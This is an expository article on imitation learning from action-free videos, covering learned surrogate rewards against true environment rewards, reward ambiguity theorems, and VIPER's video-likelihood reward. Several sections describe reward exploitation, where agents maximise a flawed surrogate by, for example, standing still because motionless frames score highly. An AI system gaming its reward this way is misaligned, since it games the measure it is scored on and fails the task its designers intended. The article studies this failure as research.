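# Learned surrogate rewards and true environment rewards in imitation from observation

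## Learning from videos without actions, and the two rewards involved

Imitation from observation is the problem of learning a task from recordings of states or images that do not show which actions the expert took. It is a type of imitation learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts, such as a robot's controller) learns from an expert's demonstrations. A demonstration usually contains both the situations the expert met and the commands the expert gave, such as the torques at a robot's joints. The commands are harder to get. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) points to the stock of online videos of people performing tasks, which contain no torques.

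Much of the work on this problem uses the videos to learn a surrogate reward, then trains the agent by trial and error to increase it. The surrogate replaces the true reward, which measures success at the task and which the agent never receives. Increasing the surrogate does not always increase the true reward, so the relationship has to be checked by experiment.

### A cart, a pole and a camera

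One example is the cart-pole swing-up, a standard task in *dm_control* (2020), a software package of simulated control problems. A cart slides from side to side with a pole hinged to it, and the pole starts hanging down. No motor drives the hinge, so the agent has to swing the pole up and keep it up by pushing only the cart. Suppose a fixed camera films this from the side.

The *state* is the complete physical situation at one step, described here by four numbers: the cart's position, the pole's angle, and the speed of each. The *observation* is what the agent receives, here the camera image. A still frame of a horizontal pole looks the same whether the pole is rising or falling, so a single image does not determine the state, and methods that work from video usually take in several frames at once. The *action* is the push, a number between −1 and 1. A *policy*, written π, is the rule by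 which the agent chooses an action from what it observes, and it may assign a probability to each possible push.

After every push the simulator computes the next state and also a *reward*, a number that in this package lies between 0 and 1 and comes close to 1 near the goal. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

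return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. This matters in the swing-up because the agent earns little while it builds up the swing and has to value a balanced pole that is still some way off. Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy by trial and error to raise its expected return, and most maximise the discounted sum internally. The *dm_control* benchmark instead scores agents on the plain sum over 1,000 steps. The maximum score is 1,000, and a total under 800 is a sure sign of a suboptimal policy. The quantity maximised in training therefore differs a little from the reported score even without a stand-in reward.

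One more definition does a good deal of work in the theory. The *visitation distribution* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state, with later steps discounted in the same way:

μ(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

If a reward depends only on the state, the expected return is the average reward under μ divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same visitation distribution therefore earn the same return under any such reward, but they can still behave differently. Torabi and colleagues give the example of two agents that circle a ring at the same speed in opposite directions, so that each occupies every point equally often. Many methods compare pairs of successive states because these pairs differ between the two agents.

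### What a film of the task leaves out

If the demonstrations included the pushes, the simplest approach would be behavioural cloning. This is ordinary supervised learning, with each situation as the input and the expert's action as the label. It fits a policy that makes the expert's actions as probable as possible, and it needs no practice in the environment. But a video without actions doesn't provide those labels. It shows the cart jerk to the left and the pole begin to lift, but not the size of the push.

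The survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains an advantage of learning without the expert's actions. Copying commands only makes sense if the expert and the learner have the same controls and respond to them in the same way. A slow robot learns nothing useful from a fast robot's motor commands. If the learner's cart were heavier than the expert's, the expert's pushes would be wrong for it, but a video of the pole swinging up and staying up would still show the goal.

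There are two main ways to learn from videos without actions. One can guess the actions and then clone them, or build a reward from the recordings and run reinforcement learning on it. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) divides the literature this way, and *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) makes much the same distinction for robot arms and hands.

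*Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) is a clear early example of the first route. The agent begins by acting at random and recording what each action did. From these records it fits an *inverse dynamics model*, which takes two successive states and returns the action that probably led from one to the other. It then uses this model to fill in the most likely action at each step of the demonstration, and trains a policy to copy those actions. In the swing-up, random pushes will seldom bring the pole near upright, so the model has little data on the part of the video that matters most. Torabi and colleagues also allow the agent to repeatedly try out its new policy, gather new records in the states it reaches, and refit the model.

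Later work changes where the knowledge of actions comes from. In *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2019) first sort the transitions seen in the demonstrations into a small set of *latent actions*. These are labels without a known meaning, each standing for whatever makes the picture change in a certain way. The method learns which label the expert would use in each state, and a short period of practice then matches the labels to real controls. Edwards and colleagues compare this to watching a friend play a video game before picking up the joystick and learning what the buttons do. A fixed set of discrete labels suits a few buttons better than a push of any strength. In *ELA*, Hsu and Stone (2026) work with continuous robot commands. They object to learning the latent actions first and freezing them, because the codes may be hard to predict from an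 image or hard to turn back into motor commands. They instead train the inverse model, the policy and the decoder together, although the decoder still needs a few demonstrations with real action labels.

Every version of the first route seems to need some true actions, whether from the agent's own random movements, a short practice phase or a few labelled recordings.

Another weakness of this route is limited coverage. A cloned policy has guidance only for situations like those in the demonstrations. A small mistake can take the agent somewhere the expert never went, where the policy's output is more or less arbitrary and the next mistake is likely to be larger. *Overcoming Knowledge Barriers* (Zhang, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2024) separates this problem from errors in the guessed actions, because even a learner with the expert's true actions would suffer from having seen too few demonstrations.

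A reward can be computed anywhere, even in situations the expert never encountered. If the pole topples in a way it never did in the demonstrations, there is no action to copy, but a scoring model can still score the new frames, and the agent can learn which pushes lead to better scores. The drawback is that the agent has to act many times after the demonstration arrives, which takes time and, for a real vehicle or robot, carries some danger. Torabi and colleagues preferred to guess actions partly for this reason. A wrong reward may also teach the agent to do the wrong thing well, a failure known as reward exploitation, which is less visible than a failure to copy the expert.

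### The true reward and its surrogate

The second route therefore involves two rewards. The *true reward*, R, is the environment's own score for the task. A model fitted to the demonstrations computes the *surrogate reward*, written R̂ and read "R-hat", and the policy trains on it instead of R. In the swing-up, the simulator calculates R from the exact angle and position, whereas the model calculates R̂ from pixels alone. R̂ is also not guaranteed to recover the aim behind the expert's behaviour. In their 2019 survey, Torabi and colleagues described hand-designed rewards of this sort as "simply estimates inferred from the demonstration data", and the description fits the learned ones too.

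During training, the agent receives R̂ at every step and never receives R. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026), which includes the swing-up among its tasks, uses this setup. The environment has a reward function that the agent does not know, and a second function derived from expert videos takes its place. After training, the researchers run the policy and add up R. Zhang and colleagues explicitly forbid the agent to use the true reward, although their simulator returns it along with its other outputs.

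The true reward R still affects what the learner watches, because most experts in this literature are programs that researchers trained on R by ordinary reinforcement learning. For their simulated control tasks, Escontrela and colleagues trained such experts with full access to the state and the true reward, ran each for 1,000 episodes, and kept the top 50 as demonstrations. The learner itself does not receive the reward values, so it has no direct way to tell that a behaviour absent from the videos is bad.

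These methods are meant for tasks where nobody has written down a reward, such as folding laundry or pouring a drink, but such tasks provide no exact figure against which to check the result. Researchers therefore test the methods in a simulator, which computes the true reward R at every step, and withhold R from the learner. They can also train the same learner a second time on R to find its *true-reward ceiling*, the performance it reaches when the reward is not the problem. People designed R too, so it may also have flaws. *dm_control* warns that it is surprisingly easy to write a task with unintended solutions, and its developers ran a variety of learning agents against each task and revised the design until they were satisfied.

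Surrogate rewards come in three main families. The first uses a *video prediction model*, which is trained on expert videos to assign a probability to the next frame given the earlier ones. The agent receives a higher reward for frames that are more probable under the model. The second uses a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell expert transitions from the agent's own, and rewards the agent for transitions classified as the expert's. The third gives the agent a higher reward for getting closer to the demonstration or for appearing further along in the task.

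Burnwal and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, into four groups. Their supervised group is largely the action-guessing route. A second group splits the policy in two, with one part choosing the next state and the other working out how to reach it. Most surrogate rewards fall into the remaining two groups. "Reward engineering" covers distances, progress estimates and rewards built from next-state predictors, while "distribution matching" tries to match the agent's visitation distribution to the expert's, most often with a discriminator. The groups overlap. Some distribution-matching methods work entirely from stored data and finish by cloning, with no practice in the environment, and Zhang and colleagues combine guessed actions with a surrogate reward in a single learner. An older division, between methods that learn a model of the environment's dynamics and methods that do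 not, has held up worse, as Burnwal and colleagues point out, because recent methods freely combine elements of both.

### World models, as judge and as practice ground

The term "world model" has different meanings across this literature. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, reserve it for a model that predicts how the environment changes under the agent's actions, such as what follows a push to the left, given the recent frames. This definition excludes a program that only produces plausible video. Zhang and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any generative model of observation sequences, whether or not it takes actions as input.

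The difference matters because there are two quite separate things one can do with such a model, and Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, list them under separate headings. It can be the source of the reward, or it can stand in for the environment, as the place where the policy trains. (A third use goes back to the first route. *Action Inference by Maximising Evidence* (2023) runs a pretrained world model in reverse, searching for the actions that make the demonstration most probable.)

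The two roles call for different training data. A model that supplies the reward learns from expert videos, usually without actions, so its predictions reflect both physics and the expert's habits. It gives a high probability to the frame in which the pole rises partly because poles can rise and partly because this expert always raised them. A model that the agent practises in must leave out the expert's habits and predict the results of a bad push as accurately as those of a good one, so it needs recordings of varied behaviour with the actions attached. The agent can then rehearse thousands of swings inside the model without moving the simulated cart or a real one.

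Zhang and colleagues use a video prediction model to score the frames the agent has collected. A separate, action-conditioned world model learns to predict those scores along with the future, and the policy trains partly on sequences imagined by this second model. The reward in those sequences is therefore an estimate of R̂, which is itself a stand-in for R. If the pole still hangs down at the end of training, the surrogate may have rewarded the wrong motion, or the world model may have predicted the physics incorrectly. Mei and colleagues report that current video models still generate objects that appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways. Measuring the true return in the simulator shows that the policy failed, but not which problem caused it. Finding the cause requires training the policy again in the simulator itself, on the same R̂.

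## Why good demonstrations do not determine the right reward

An agent whose visitation distribution matches the expert's earns the same return as the expert under any reward that depends only on the state, even if it never learns the true reward. The argument that perfect demonstrations should therefore be enough is valid, but in practice most of its premises hold only roughly.

### Why matching the expert should be enough

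Suppose the expert earns a high true return, the true reward R depends only on the state, and the agent acts in the same environment as the expert. If training brings the agent's visitation distribution close to the expert's, then the agent's true return must also be close to the expert's, and therefore high.

A standard measure of closeness is the *total variation distance*, or TV. To compute it, take the difference between the two visitation distributions at each state, ignore the signs, add everything up and halve the total. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no state in common. Write J for the expected return of a policy. Since J is the average reward under the visitation distribution μ, divided by 1 − γ, the difference in return is

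J(agent) − J(expert) = [1 / (1 − γ)] × Σ [μ_agent(s) − μ_expert(s)] × R(s)

where the sum runs over all states. If R lies between 0 and R_max, the worst case puts R_max on every state that one of the two visits more often and 0 on all the others. The differences on those states add up to exactly TV, so

|J(agent) − J(expert)| ≤ R_max × TV / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a maximum reward R_max of 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100. If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.05, the agent's return differs from the expert's by at most 5.

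Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, prove a version of this for video. They compare pairs of successive summaries that a network computes from recent frames, and assume that each summary keeps all the information in the history about the true state. Their bound has an extra factor of 2 because their R_max bounds the reward's absolute value, so R can range from −R_max to R_max.

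The bound holds for every reward in the range at once, so the learner doesn't have to identify R. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of working out a reward function from behaviour. If the purpose is imitation, the inferred reward doesn't have to be the expert's real one, as long as it helps the learner imitate.

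### Rewards that depend on actions

Many true rewards depend on more than the state. For instance, they may penalize effort. A robot on a circular track might be able to move from one square to the next by walking or jumping, with a true reward of 1 per step, minus 0.5 if it jumps. If the expert always walks and the learner always jumps, both visit the same squares in the same order, so they look identical in a video that records only positions. But with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the expert's return is 100 and the learner's is 50.

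Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, give an exact account of what goes missing. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. If agent and expert share the same dynamics, then

divergence over state-action pairs = divergence over state pairs + divergence over actions, given the state pair

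The proof compares the learner and the expert on triples of state, action and next state. The environment produces the next state in the same way for both, so adding it to the state-action pair adds no divergence. The divergence over triples is the sum of a part for the two states and a part for the action that connected them. The action part is the "inverse dynamics disagreement" of the paper's title, and it cannot be negative. The divergence over state pairs is therefore at most the divergence over state-action pairs, but a small divergence over state pairs puts no upper limit on the divergence over state-action pairs. On the circular track, the divergence over state pairs is zero, while the divergence over state-action pairs is infinite because the learner always takes actions that the expert never takes.

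The disagreement disappears if only one action can lead from a given state to a given next state. This is nearly true of the cart-pole, where a different push produces a different motion, but not of a robot hand with redundant joints, where many combinations of forces produce the same change of pose. Zhu, Dai and colleagues note in *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (2021) that when several actions fit one transition, no method can minimise the disagreement without knowing the expert's actions. Giammarino and colleagues find the same obstacle in terms of return. When the reward depends on actions, their bound gains a second term, which measures how differently the agent and expert choose among the actions that fit a transition. The learner cannot compute this term.

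Yang, Ma and colleagues tested the effect in a gridworld, where they could vary how many interchangeable actions move the agent to a neighbouring square. They compared GAIL, a discriminator method that takes state-action pairs as input, with GAIfO, which takes pairs of states instead. With one action per move, the two earned the same true reward. As the number of actions grew, both scores dropped, but GAIfO's dropped more. They proposed adding a bonus for varied actions and varied states, which lowers an upper bound on the disagreement rather than the disagreement itself. The scores below are true returns on four simulated tasks, three of which involve a walking or running body.

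| Task | GAIfO (state pairs) | State pairs with the bonus | GAIL (state-action pairs) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 198 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Hopper | 1,021 | 3,301 | 3,250 | 3,646 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,955 | 5,699 | 6,279 | 5,989 |
| Ant | −1,415 | 2,800 | 5,509 | 5,747 |

The gap is negligible on the simple cart-pole and very large on the four-legged Ant, which fits the theory. But a bonus for variety also helps an agent explore, so some of the improvement may have little to do with missing actions. The gridworld gives clearer evidence because the experimenters changed the number of actions directly.

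How much this matters depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues defend matching state pairs by arguing that it recovers the expert's effect on the environment, whatever movements produced it. If the reward depends only on states or pairs of states, matching state pairs is enough for the guarantee to hold.

### How an almost perfect copy can fail

The other weak premise is that the agent's visitation distribution comes close to the expert's. With a finite number of demonstrations the learner doesn't know the expert's distribution exactly, and some states that the expert occasionally visits will be missing from the data altogether. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) analyses a method for which the whole expected loss comes from episodes that reach such unrecorded states. For an expert that always acts the same way in a given state, and a learner that already knows the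 dynamics, the expected loss is at most the smaller of

H × √(S / N) and S × H^1.5 / N

up to a constant factor, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and N the number of demonstrations. With 100 steps and 1,000 states, it takes about 100,000 demonstrations to bring this limit down to 10 out of a possible 100. Real losses may be much smaller, since this is a worst case. On the other hand, the method copies the expert's actions exactly in every recorded state and matches distributions only elsewhere, and a learner without action labels cannot do that.

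Camera images make the comparison harder still. A new image almost never matches a recorded one pixel for pixel, so the total variation distance between the agent's frames and the recorded ones is practically 1 and the bound is uninformative. Practical methods therefore compare images using a learned model. The model determines which differences count, and it may respond to irrelevant details such as the background.

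Even a small mismatch with the demonstration can cause failure if it falls in the wrong place. Suppose an expert video has 100 frames and the task is complete only in the last 5. The true reward is 1 in those frames and 0 before them, so the expert's undiscounted return is 5. One policy reproduces the first 95 frames and then fails, perhaps by dropping the cup it was about to set down. Another matches only 25 of the expert's frames, but these include the last 5, and it succeeds.

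| Policy | Frames matched | TV from the expert | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy that fails | 95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Loose copy that succeeds | 25 | 0.75 | 5 |

A score that counts matching frames is higher for the failure, at 95 against 25. This is consistent with the guarantee. Without discounting, the bound is the number of steps times R_max times TV, or 100 × 1 × 0.05 = 5, and the failing policy loses exactly 5, which is all the reward the expert earned. The bound limits the loss as a share of the highest conceivable return, and when the true reward is rare, a small share of that maximum can be the expert's entire return.

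The video contains no failures, so the learner cannot tell from it that losing the last 5 frames is worse than losing any other 5. When the match is imperfect, the learner has to choose between departures from the expert, and the right choice depends on the true reward.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The expert's video is equally compatible with the true reward, which is given for completing the task, and with a reward of 1 for every frame on the expert's path. Assuming that nobody can finish sooner, the expert gets the maximum under both, 5 under one and 100 under the other. But the two rewards rank the two imperfect policies in opposite orders.

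This ambiguity has been known since the field began. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem, because the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for a certain kind of partly random expert, it helps to observe the expert's actions under two different discount factors or in environments that differ enough from each other, but a set of videos of one task in one setting provides neither kind of variation.

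Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies as it was. A less obvious case is *potential shaping*, which picks any function Φ of the state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ into

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Summing the discounted rewards along an episode cancels every Φ term except −Φ at the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list one more harmless change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the average. Two reward functions rank all policies identically only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. No such combination turns a reward for completion into a reward for staying on the path.

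An expert who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one. Many methods assume a *Boltzmann-rational* expert, who chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return still obtainable after that action and β sets how consistent the expert is. Such an expert makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the learner can infer how bad each mistake is from how often it occurs. If the model is correct and the learner knows the expert's action probabilities in every state, only the harmless ambiguity remains. Videos without actions give the learner much less information than this. Keeping only the best recordings, as Escontrela and colleagues did, makes this worse by discarding much of the evidence about failure.

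### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

A method that infers a reward must assume how the expert's behaviour depends on it. Boltzmann rationality is one such *behavioural model*, but real people do not follow it exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024) study how wrong the inferred reward can be when the behavioural model is only slightly wrong. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it could not distinguish small errors from large ones. The 2024 paper uses a distance that ignores the harmless changes. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when one reward is the negative of the other.

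Skalse and Abate show that if the observed policy differs from the assumed one by any amount, however small, no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee that the error in the inferred reward is below any threshold less than 1. For example, an expert with very faint preferences acts almost at random, and so does an expert with equally faint preferences in the opposite direction. Their policies are nearly identical even though their rewards are opposite, so a tiny error in observing the policy is enough to mistake one expert for the other.

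If the discount rate the method assumes differs even slightly from the expert's, the method also cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. This is because potential shaping cancels only when the shaping term uses the same γ as the return. Otherwise, a little of Φ is left over at each step, and since Φ can be arbitrarily large, the leftover can outweigh the real reward. Skalse and Abate prove the same limit for errors in the assumed dynamics of the environment. However, a wrong guess about β, the expert's consistency, does not harm the inferred ranking.

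These theorems rule out guarantees, but they do not imply that errors are typically large. Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower set of candidate rewards, or a weaker notion of distance, might allow better results, and they cite experiments in which a more accurate model of the expert reduced the error. They also aim to find out what a person wants, which requires the right reward, whereas an imitator can use a wrong reward as long as it leads to the right behaviour. The results seem most relevant to surrogate rewards when the learner has to rely on the reward away from the demonstrations, and when the expert is a human whose body and discount rate nobody knows exactly. In most simulated benchmarks, the expert is a program, and the researchers know its body and discount rate.

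### Fitting the data or solving the task

If many rewards are consistent with the demonstrations, choosing the one that fits them best may be the wrong aim. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this aim data alignment and contrast it with task alignment. They define a task by a set of acceptable policies and a partial ranking of all policies. A reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. In the 100-frame example, a reward for completion is task-aligned, but a reward for matching frames is not, even though it fits the video perfectly.

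A remedy called PAGAR keeps a set of candidate rewards. For each candidate r, it computes the expert's return minus the highest return any policy could get under r. This margin is zero if the expert is optimal and negative otherwise. The set contains every reward whose margin is at least a threshold δ, so it admits rewards under which the expert is good but not the best. The *regret* of a policy under r is how far its return falls short of the best policy's, and PAGAR looks for the policy that minimizes the largest regret over the set.

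In practice, this means training two policies on a changing reward. The antagonist trains to maximize the current reward. The protagonist trains on the same reward and also learns from the antagonist's experience. The algorithm then adjusts the reward to widen the gap between them, with a penalty for leaving the candidate set, and repeats. At the end, it keeps only the protagonist.

A worst-case rule of this kind is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Suppose the learner can manage only the two imperfect policies from the 100-frame example, and the candidates are a reward for completing the task and a reward for matching frames. The close copy has a regret of 5 under the first, and the loose copy has a regret of 70 under the second, so the rule picks the close copy, which fails the task. If both rewards are rescaled so that the better policy under each scores 1, the worst regrets become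 1 for the close copy and about 0.74 for the loose copy, so the rule picks the loose copy, which completes the task. Zhou and Li's theorems exclude such cases by requiring, roughly, that some policy be close enough to the demonstrations to do well under all the candidates.

The first tests of PAGAR used small grid mazes, where the agent sees only the area in front of it and the true reward is zero unless it reaches the target. Given ten demonstrations, PAGAR learned good policies from less practice than GAIL and a variant of it called VAIL. With a single demonstration, it also learned much faster than VAIL. PAGAR again did better than the standard methods when the ten demonstrations came from one maze and the agent trained in three different ones. The gains were more modest on simulated walking bodies, where PAGAR reached about the same performance as an existing method in fewer iterations.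 When the agent could learn only from stored data, PAGAR raised the average score from 80.8 to 92.9 on HalfCheetah and from 113.3 to 121 on Ant, but left it at 108.4 on Walker2d. The HalfCheetah baseline varied a good deal between its four runs.

Zhou and Li expect their conditions to hold more easily in tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, and the mazes are of this type. The guarantee also requires the candidate set to contain a task-aligned reward, and nothing in the demonstrations confirms that it does. Zhou and Li propose tuning δ, which controls the size of the set, according to how well learning turns out. But judging that takes some knowledge of the true reward, which is supposed to be hidden. They also say that PAGAR works around the ambiguity without resolving it. The discriminators in these experiments took the expert's actions as input, so the results don't establish how well PAGAR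 works from video alone.

### When the learner cannot do what the expert did

Sometimes the learner could not copy the expert even with unlimited data and perfect training. A self-driving car may fail to recognise a hand gesture that a human driver understands, and a humanoid robot has different joints from a person. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the expert's policy lies outside the set of policies available to the learner. It separates the resulting error from errors caused by too few demonstrations or incomplete training, because neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it.

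The guarantee is weaker here. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, one method loses at most about 6 × TV / (1 − γ), where TV is now the distance between the expert and the closest policy the learner could adopt, measured over states and actions. With the earlier figures of 0.05 for TV and 0.99 for γ, this allows a loss of 30 out of 100, compared with 5 before. The method also needs to know the dynamics and compare every pair of available policies, and that comparison is infeasible for neural networks.

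A lower bound shows that no efficient method works in general. For some tasks with H steps and two actions per step, any algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to the number of available policies, which can be as high as 2^H, or about 10^30 for 100 steps. Letting the learner ask for the value of any action under the expert's policy doesn't help, as *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also establishes. Using only stored data doesn't avoid the problem either, since *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) reports that finding the closest available policy without further practice is computationally intractable.

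Differences in dynamics raise a related problem. Zhou and Li quote a bound, due to Viano and colleagues, on the loss when the demonstrations come from an environment that behaves differently from the learner's:

loss ≤ 2γ × R_max × (largest TV between the two environments' next-state distributions) / (1 − γ)²

The square in the denominator makes this bound very loose for long tasks. With γ at 0.99 and R_max at 1, a difference of 0.001 in the dynamics allows a loss of about 20 out of a maximum return of 100.

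Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner that cannot avoid some mistakes has to practise in the environment to discover which mistakes are serious. To reduce this practice, earlier methods started the learner from states in the expert's demonstrations. This can waste effort when the learner cannot reach those states on its own. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never manage to get there. The learner may also reach a state but be unable to continue as the expert did. For example, a robot arm might bring a peg to a hole but lack the sense of touch it needs to insert it.

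Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between training a discriminator, which supplies the reward, and improving the policy on that reward from chosen starting states. They prove that the unavoidable part of its loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task if, at the expert's states, the available policies allow nearly as much improvement as unrestricted actions would. They also show that starting states help most when they cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can carry out.

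The experiments support this. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. Among the methods that used practice, only GUITAR solved it, while one that started from the expert's states and one that always started from the beginning failed. GUITAR learned faster in a milder version, where a time limit kept the robot out of the second half of the maze. It also learned faster than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning when the researchers changed the lengths of the robot's limbs and the range of its joints. Simple cloning did poorly throughout.

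However, the starting states in these main experiments came from the best policy available to the learner, which a learner would not have in advance. The demonstrations also included actions, and restarting from an arbitrary state is easy only in a simulator. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add that their analysis ignores whether a policy can recover from a mistake, which matters for tasks like walking along a cliff.

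When the true reward is hidden, the researchers define the "best available" policy as the one with the smallest shortfall from the expert under the least favourable reward in a chosen class. In the blocked maze, they could mark a second goal as the best one within reach. The expert's video alone would show a learner a route it cannot take, but not whether to stop at the barrier or head somewhere else.

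## Rewards from the likelihood of a video model

A video prediction reward is higher for frames that are more probable under a model of the expert's videos. But a sequence can be highly probable under the model and still look nothing like what the expert does. Later methods differ mainly in how they address this problem.

### How VIPER works

VIPER, short for Video Prediction Rewards, is the method that Escontrela and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its first stage uses only expert videos. One network compresses each 64 × 64 image into a small grid of codes. Each code comes from a learned dictionary of 1,024 entries and describes roughly one patch of the picture. The grid is 8 × 8 for the *dm_control* tasks, and 16 × 16 for Atari games and for RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then learns to predict the codes one after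 another, from the earlier codes in the same frame and from the preceding frames. The log-probabilities of a frame's codes add up to the log-probability of the frame. (Strictly, this is the log-probability of the compressed frame, which stands in for that of the pixels because the exact figure is intractable.)

The researchers then freeze the model and start reinforcement learning. At every step the agent chooses an action, the environment returns a new frame, and the frozen model scores that frame:

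r = ln p(next frame | recent frames) + β × exploration bonus

The program stores the transition with this reward, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy on the stored transitions. The agent's actions affect the reward only through the frames they lead to.

The logarithm of a probability is at most 0, so the first term, measured in nats, penalizes surprising frames. Suppose an 8 × 8 frame has 64 codes and the model gave each of them a probability of 0.99. The frame then scores 64 × ln 0.99, or about −0.64 nats. If four of the codes cover a moving arm and the model gave each of those only 0.5, the score drops to about −3.38 nats, so a small uncertain region can outweigh the rest of the frame.

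On the *dm_control* tasks, VIPER came close to expert performance without any task reward. The video model can also generalise a little beyond its training videos. Escontrela and colleagues trained it on videos of one type of robot arm performing 30 tasks and another performing 23, with 20 tasks in common. Using the model's reward, one of the arms then learned to handle a saucepan, although the videos never showed that arm doing so.

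### Why the most likely behaviour is not the expert's

Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the main flaw with a weighted coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Among all sequences of 1,000 flips, the single most probable is 1,000 heads in a row:

- all heads: 1,000 × ln 0.6 ≈ −510.8 nats
- 600 heads and 400 tails: 600 × ln 0.6 + 400 × ln 0.4 ≈ −673.0 nats

Any particular sequence with 600 heads is far less probable than the all-heads sequence. But there are so many sequences with about 600 heads that real flips almost always produce one of them, and nobody will ever see all heads. An agent that could choose how the coin lands, and was rewarded with the log-probability of each flip, would choose heads every time. Similarly, the most likely image under a model trained on handwritten digits is often an empty background with no digit.

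The remedy is to match the whole distribution of the expert's videos instead of looking for its peak. Write q for the distribution of videos that the agent produces and p for the model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ln q − ln p] = E_q[−ln p] − H(q)

The first term is the cross-entropy, the average surprise of the agent's videos under the model. The second, H(q) = −E_q[ln q], is the entropy of the agent's videos, a measure of how varied they are. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising E_q[ln p] + H(q). Both parts split into sums over time steps, so the reward at each step should be ln p(next frame | earlier frames) plus the entropy of the agent's next frame given the earlier ones. VIPER replaces this entropy with an exploration bonus weighted by β.

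The coin shows how much the weight matters. If the agent gets heads at rate h, its average score per flip is

h ln 0.6 + (1 − h) ln 0.4 + β × [−h ln h − (1 − h) ln(1 − h)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives h / (1 − h) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β).

| Weight β | Best rate of heads |
|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 |

The agent matches the original coin's probabilities only when β = 1. A smaller weight makes it choose the expert's most common behaviour more often than the expert does, and a larger one makes it act more randomly.

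In practice, VIPER replaces this entropy with one of two exploration bonuses. Plan2Explore trains several models of the environment and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to reproduce the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The bonus is the first network's error, which is large for unfamiliar observations. Neither bonus measures entropy in nats, so β = 1 loses the special meaning it has in the derivation. Both also tend to shrink with experience. After a million flips, neither side of the coin is novel, but the entropy of the flips is the same as at the start. If the bonus falls to zero, the best rate of heads returns to 1.

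Escontrela and colleagues found that the policy's behaviour collapsed when the exploration weight β was 0 and that performance improved as they raised β. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because exploration bonuses also stop an agent from settling too early on mediocre behaviour, which can happen even with a good reward. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Robots that stand still

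In control tasks, the counterpart of all heads is often a robot that does not move. A good model should give a low probability to a sudden stop in the middle of an expert's movement. But after several motionless frames, the safest prediction is another motionless frame. With the figures from the 64-code example, 250 still frames would score about 680 nats higher than 250 frames of competent movement.

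On RLBench, VIPER's video model gave high likelihoods to stationary sequences when it used the full frame rate, and the resulting policies rarely moved or touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because the arm started slowly in the demonstrations and the control frequency was high, which made neighbouring frames almost identical. They kept only every fourth frame, both for training the model and for computing the reward. This increased the movement between frames and solved the problem well enough for the policies to learn.

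Context length matters for a similar reason. Without earlier frames as input, the model rewards each image only for how common it is in the expert videos, so the agent can find a common image and stay there. Longer contexts improved performance on the *dm_control* tasks, with diminishing returns. Even with context, an unchanging image can earn a high reward. Zhang and colleagues found this when their cart left the camera's view and the static background received a high likelihood.

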